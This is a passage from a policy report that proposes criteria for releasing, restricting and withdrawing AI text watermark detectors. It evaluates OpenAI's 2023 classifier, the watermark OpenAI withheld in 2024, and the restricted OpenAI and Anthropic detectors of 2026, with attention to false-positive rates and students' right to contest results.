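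A public key also wouldn't stop people from reading too much into a correct result, and they might find the result more convincing because it is cryptographic. The developer couldn't easily reverse the decision to publish the key. It can shut down a web page or narrow a list of approved users, but people who have copied the key can keep testing every text it covers, including those written years earlier.

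## What criteria should govern release, restriction and withdrawal?

Developers should use separate criteria for deciding whether to mark content, give a detector to selected users, or release one to the public, because each step can harm different people. They should also announce in advance what would make them withdraw a tool, and consider the harm of withholding one. By these standards, OpenAI should have given its 2023 classifier only to testers, and the reasons it gave in 2024 did not justify leaving ChatGPT's text unmarked. The restricted text detectors of 2026 meet these standards better, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said exactly what would end the restrictions.

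### Where published proposals agree and conflict

Public bodies, researchers and companies broadly agree that no single method suits every purpose. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a review by the US standards institute NIST, concludes that a technique's value depends on who uses it and for what. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, found that no text watermark yet meets all the AI Act's requirements. Puccetti's study for the European Commission agrees.

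They also agree that a correct result can mislead. NIST warns that a picture can pass every technical check and still deceive people if someone takes it out of context. Partnership on AI (2023) asks companies that build tools for synthetic media to be open about the tools' limitations. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* reports that all its case studies showed that disclosure fails when people don't understand what it means.

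The proposals conflict over how much a detector should reveal. Puccetti wants users to see a confidence score and an explanation so that they can decide whether to trust the result. Microsoft's report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, instead recommends that classifiers show no scores, because scores help people learn how to fool the detector. It also recommends giving access only to trusted partners and limiting the number of checks. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes the underlying problem that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it.

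A developer can largely meet both demands by publishing the detector's overall error rates and giving exact scores for individual texts only to researchers and people affected by a result. Teachers need the overall rates to judge how much to trust a flag, and an attacker can learn little from them about any particular text.

Public access raises a similar conflict. Puccetti proposes a public website, backed by a trusted authority, that would check text for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating company's detector. Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* recommends tiered access instead, though that advice is about classifiers. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest that civil society organisations could vet users and lose their own access if they vetted poorly.

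*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends showing the public only high-confidence results. It lists 60 possible combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from files and matched against a database). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on a valid C2PA record that matched the file exactly. The report concentrates on images, audio and video. Text copied from a chatbot has no such record, so applying the same rule to it would permanently keep watermark results from the public, however accurate they became. That seems too strict. The report's definition of high confidence also favours C2PA, which Microsoft, the report's publisher, helped to found.

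There is also no agreement on how many false flags are acceptable. Puccetti notes that researchers usually compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, but that a provider with heavy traffic might want fewer than one in a million. A provider that checks a million unmarked texts a day would average about 10,000 false flags a day at the first rate and fewer than one at the second. Souverain points out that the balance between false flags and missed detections is partly a moral choice. No test can settle it, so developers should at least say what balance they chose and why.

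### Separate tests for marking and detection

A watermark can harm users by affecting the model's behaviour or users' privacy, even if nobody runs a detector. But it doesn't need a high detection rate to be worth adding, because a missed watermark does little damage until someone treats the failure to detect it as proof that a person wrote the text.

The danger of a restricted detector comes from its users' power over others. A school or an employer may run few checks, but each can lead to someone losing a degree or a job. Restricting access can also be unfair to those left out. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that people in poorer countries could have little access unless someone funds organisations to vet and help users.

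Making a detector public increases the risk of casual accusations and large numbers of false positives, and gives people more opportunities to study the watermark. A public detector therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate than one that only trained researchers use.

| Criterion | Marking | Restricted detector | Public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | State the purpose and who may read the mark later | Name the permitted users and decisions | State which questions the tool can't answer |
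| Performance | Test quality and safety behaviour with the key in use | Publish error rates by language, length, subject and writer group | Publish the same rates, with far fewer false positives |
| Results | Not applicable | Allow "no conclusion" and give researchers scores | Allow "no conclusion" and withhold exact scores |
| Right to contest | Let auditors confirm that the mark doesn't identify users | Require users to share results and check comparison texts | Let anyone repeat a check and request a review |
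| Outside testing | Supply marked and unmarked samples | Allow checks in bulk | Complete independent tests before opening |
| After release | Retest each new model | Retest and track overturned results | Do the same and watch for misuse |
| Withdrawal | State what would stop marking | State what would suspend access | State what would close or narrow the tool |
| Withholding | Assess what readers lose | Assess who has no access | Assess what people use instead |

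Many of these criteria come from published proposals. NIST supports matching tools to uses, Puccetti supports comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate and across subjects, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* supports reporting uncertainty in results and continuing to test tools after release. Nemecek and colleagues called for a way to dispute results. This report adds separate tests for the three decisions, error rates by writer group, withdrawal triggers and a duty to assess withholding.

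### Error rates and outside tests

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. If 10% of writers have a false-positive rate of 1% and everyone else has a rate of zero, the overall rate is only 0.1%. Developers should therefore publish separate rates for people writing in a second language and for other groups whose rates they have reason to suspect are different.

This applies to watermarks too, even though their detectors don't measure writing style. Dao and colleagues found that an unlucky key can favour common phrases, so a group of writers who rely on the same stock phrases could be falsely flagged more often than the calculated rate predicts.

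To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 human-written passages and get no false positives. Testing 24 languages, three lengths, and native and second-language writers separately makes 144 combinations, or 432,000 passages. A large developer could run that many checks cheaply, but would find it harder to collect enough human writing in the smaller languages by people whose language background is known. Where there isn't enough, the developer should say that the rate is unknown instead of quoting the average.

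Text length matters for the same reason. Puccetti reports that marking methods perform much worse on texts shorter than 30 to 50 words. A detector should return "no conclusion" for a 60-word paragraph unless its error rates for paragraphs of that length have been published.

A developer's own laboratory results are a poor substitute for an outside test. In a contest to detect deepfake videos, one entry ranked first on videos that Facebook had made for the contest, with about 83% accuracy. On videos from real users, it ranked 905th with about 57% accuracy, according to Leibowicz and colleagues. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best entry on users' videos reached only 65%.

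Outside testers should also try to fool the detector, because ordinary samples don't show how well it withstands deliberate deception. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an experiment in which the success rate of one kind of attack on a detector fell from 41% to 2% after researchers trained the detector on examples of the attack. Testers should first report any weaknesses they find privately, to give the developer time to respond.

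### What should a result say?

Puccetti gives "95% likelihood that it was created through Generative AI" as an example of a result that is easy to understand. Such a figure is usually unjustified, because the likelihood depends on how common AI-generated text is among the texts people check.

The word "created" is also misleading, because a watermark shows only that a model processed the text. A durable watermark is more likely to mislead, because it can remain after a person has changed what the text says.

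A better result might read: "This passage contains a pattern that Claude uses. Claude may have written, translated or rephrased it. The result does not show whose ideas these are or whether anyone broke a rule. About one in 1,000 unmarked passages of this length gives the same result." The developer would replace "one in 1,000" with its own measured rate.

A detector should never label a negative result "human-written". If the text is too short, or in a language the developer hasn't tested, the detector should display that reason and give no verdict. This will make the tool seem less useful, and some customers will prefer a competitor that always gives an answer, which is a good reason for a common standard.

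The EU Code has rules for presenting detection results, but Bontcheva and colleagues made guidance on interpreting those results optional, even for schools. Guidance should be compulsory wherever a developer lets schools use its detector, since a teacher who misreads a correct result can do as much harm as a false positive.

### How could someone contest a result?

A person can't contest a result without seeing it. The EU Code lets users request a signed copy of the result, which would help because Bontcheva and colleagues require the copy to include a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time of the check. An accused student could use the hash to confirm that the school tested the right version of the essay.

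But the school runs the check, so the student depends on the school to request the copy and pass it on. Developers should give schools access only if they agree to do this and to check other samples of the student's writing. The terms should also require someone who wasn't involved in the accusation to decide the case by a deadline, since a right to contest an accusation is worth much less if the decision takes months.

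The developer can check whether the detector worked properly, but it can't decide whether the student cheated, because that depends on the school's rules. An independent body should be able to repeat the developer's check. Schools should have to report overturned accusations to the developer, without naming students, so the developer learns about mistakes its own tests missed.

### When should a developer withdraw a detector?

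A developer that sets criteria for withdrawing a tool before releasing it can't quietly lower its standards once customers depend on the tool. It can also point to those criteria when critics demand a withdrawal over a screenshot of one embarrassing error.

Suppose a developer publishes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and retests each of the 144 combinations on 10,000 new human-written passages every few months. It should expect about ten false flags per combination in each round. It might promise to act if any combination produced 20 or more, which is at least twice the published rate.

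A given combination will reach 20 by chance about 0.3% of the time, but with 144 combinations, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will do so in each round. The developer should therefore suspend the detector for the affected group and repeat the test with different passages. If the rate is still too high, the problem is probably the key or the threshold, and the developer should fix it before restoring access.

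Other triggers could include a security breach, a detection rate below a published minimum, or evidence that users are ignoring the conditions of access. The response should match the problem. Poor results in one language are a reason to stop checking that language, but a developer may need to close the whole detector if a key leaks. Developers should publish the measurements behind each withdrawal, which OpenAI didn't do in 2023.

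The EU Code does not specify when a company should withdraw a detector. It requires a company to replace any detector it retires, which protects people who rely on the tool but could also tempt the company to keep an unreliable one running while it builds another. It would be better to stop showing results to the public immediately and let researchers and regulators keep testing the faulty version. The AI Act would still require the company to restore detection.

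### What does withholding cost?

Developers tend to describe the harm a tool might do and say much less about what happens without it. A school that can't use a watermark detector still suspects students, and may rely on worse evidence.

The benefit of releasing a watermark detector depends on whether it replaces worse evidence or adds to it. Teachers might wrongly suspect 40 of 1,000 human-written essays, in line with the 4% error rate that Davis cited, while the detector wrongly flags one. Replacing the teachers' suspicions with the detector would then spare at least 39 students. But if the school kept acting on those suspicions and also used the detector, it could wrongly accuse 41. The detector can replace only some of the suspicions, because it finds only one company's text.

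A developer assessing the effects of withholding a tool should ask who would have used it, what they will use instead and how many errors that will cause. It should also consider fact-checkers who miss a propaganda campaign without the tool and researchers who can't measure the tool's accuracy. It may include lost customers, but should list them separately from harm to the public.

Restrictions need a review date as well. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises recommendations from the deepfake contest, which included giving detection code to selected parties at once and to everyone after 6 to 12 months. A fixed period may not suit a watermark with a secret key, since publishing the key would let other people add the mark. A developer could still promise to publish new error rates within a year and explain why it was keeping, loosening or tightening the restrictions.

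### How three decisions measure up

The table judges each decision on what the public knows. "Unknown" means that the developer may have met the criterion privately.

| Criterion | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | OpenAI's watermark, withheld in 2024 | OpenAI's text detector, 2026 | Anthropic's text detector, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Failed | Unknown | Passed | Partly passed |
| Published error rates | Partly passed | Failed | Partly passed | None known |
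| "No conclusion" and careful wording | Partly passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Right to contest | Failed | Unknown | Not yet needed | Unknown |
| Outside testing | Only after release | None known | Under way | Researchers may apply |
| Monitoring | Partly passed | Not applicable | Unknown | Unknown |
| Withdrawal triggers or review date | Failed | Failed | None known | None known |
| Harm of withholding | Not assessed publicly | Failed | None known | None known |

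#### The 2023 classifier

The classifier failed mainly because OpenAI offered it to teachers without evaluating it on student essays. Its 9% false-positive rate on difficult texts was also far too high for a public tool that people might use against individuals. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that figure and for including an "unclear" verdict. One advantage of public access was that accused students could run the classifier on their own earlier work.

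A restricted trial could have exposed some of the problems within weeks. ChatGPT was only two months old, so schools had plenty of essays that students had almost certainly written without it. If the detector's false-positive rate for second-language students had been twice its overall 9%, 200 of their essays would have produced about 36 false flags instead of 18, a difference too large to put down to chance. So a trial might have revealed the bias that OpenAI later reported signs of.

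Withdrawing the classifier was the right decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its accuracy had fallen, how many students it had harmed or what feedback OpenAI received. OpenAI also didn't publicly compare the classifier with the commercial detectors that schools would go on using. The classifier was so weak that such a comparison might still have supported withdrawing it.

#### The watermark withheld in 2024

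OpenAI would probably have passed the quality part of the marking test, since it had reportedly found that the watermark didn't make ChatGPT's text worse. It's unknown whether OpenAI had checked the watermark's effect on refusals and other safety behaviour with the key it planned to use. A responsible company would have had to check this before launch.

A public detector might well have failed, given OpenAI's concerns about evasion and stigma. OpenAI published no error rates by text length or language, so outsiders can't judge whether a restricted detector would have been accurate enough for schools.

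The decision fails the withholding test because OpenAI based its choice about whether to mark text at all on objections to detection. In its public explanation, OpenAI described the risks of release but not the harm of leaving schools with worse evidence.

#### The restricted text detectors of 2026

OpenAI's terms are strict but suit a detector whose performance outsiders are still measuring. They exclude checking students' essays for cheating, so students should have no accusations to contest. OpenAI's published detection rates are only partly adequate, because they lack exact figures for the languages it strengthened and false-positive rates for the key it uses.

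Anthropic lets educational organisations apply for access, which could do more good but makes safeguards more urgent. It doesn't seem to have published comparable error rates for Claude's watermark. Its access terms may require schools to share results with students, but if so, students need to know about that requirement. Until Anthropic publishes both the error rates and the terms, a school should not use a positive result as the main evidence against anyone.

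Neither company has announced a date or a measurable standard for widening access, and the EU Code doesn't set one either. An independent body should set the standard, so that the companies don't decide when their own detectors are good enough for wider access.

### Are the criteria too strict or too loose?

Developers could use strict criteria as an excuse to withhold everything. No text watermark would pass if it had to be perfectly reliable, survive all editing and work with every other company's detector. OpenAI's reasons for waiting in 2024 show how a company can use real limitations to justify doing nothing.

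Public release and release to researchers should have separate tests. A detector that fails the test for public release may still be good enough for researchers, and failing either test is no reason to leave text unmarked. The developer should have to offer the detector as widely as its test results allow, or publish its reasons for not doing so. Small companies could rely on shared tests, since the EU Code already lets them use detectors from other companies.

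Under loose criteria, the developer benefits from releasing a tool while its mistakes harm the people it wrongly flags. A warning to use results carefully doesn't change this, because a teacher may ignore it, and a wrongly flagged student still has to find old drafts and attend a hearing.

Developers would take more care if they bore some of that cost, for example by paying for an independent review whenever someone contested a result that might lead to a penalty. Ten times as many contested false flags would then cost a developer about ten times as much to review. Developers would also pay for reviews of some correct results, because some guilty students would contest them. A developer that found this too expensive could forbid the use of its detector in disciplinary cases and still offer it for research.
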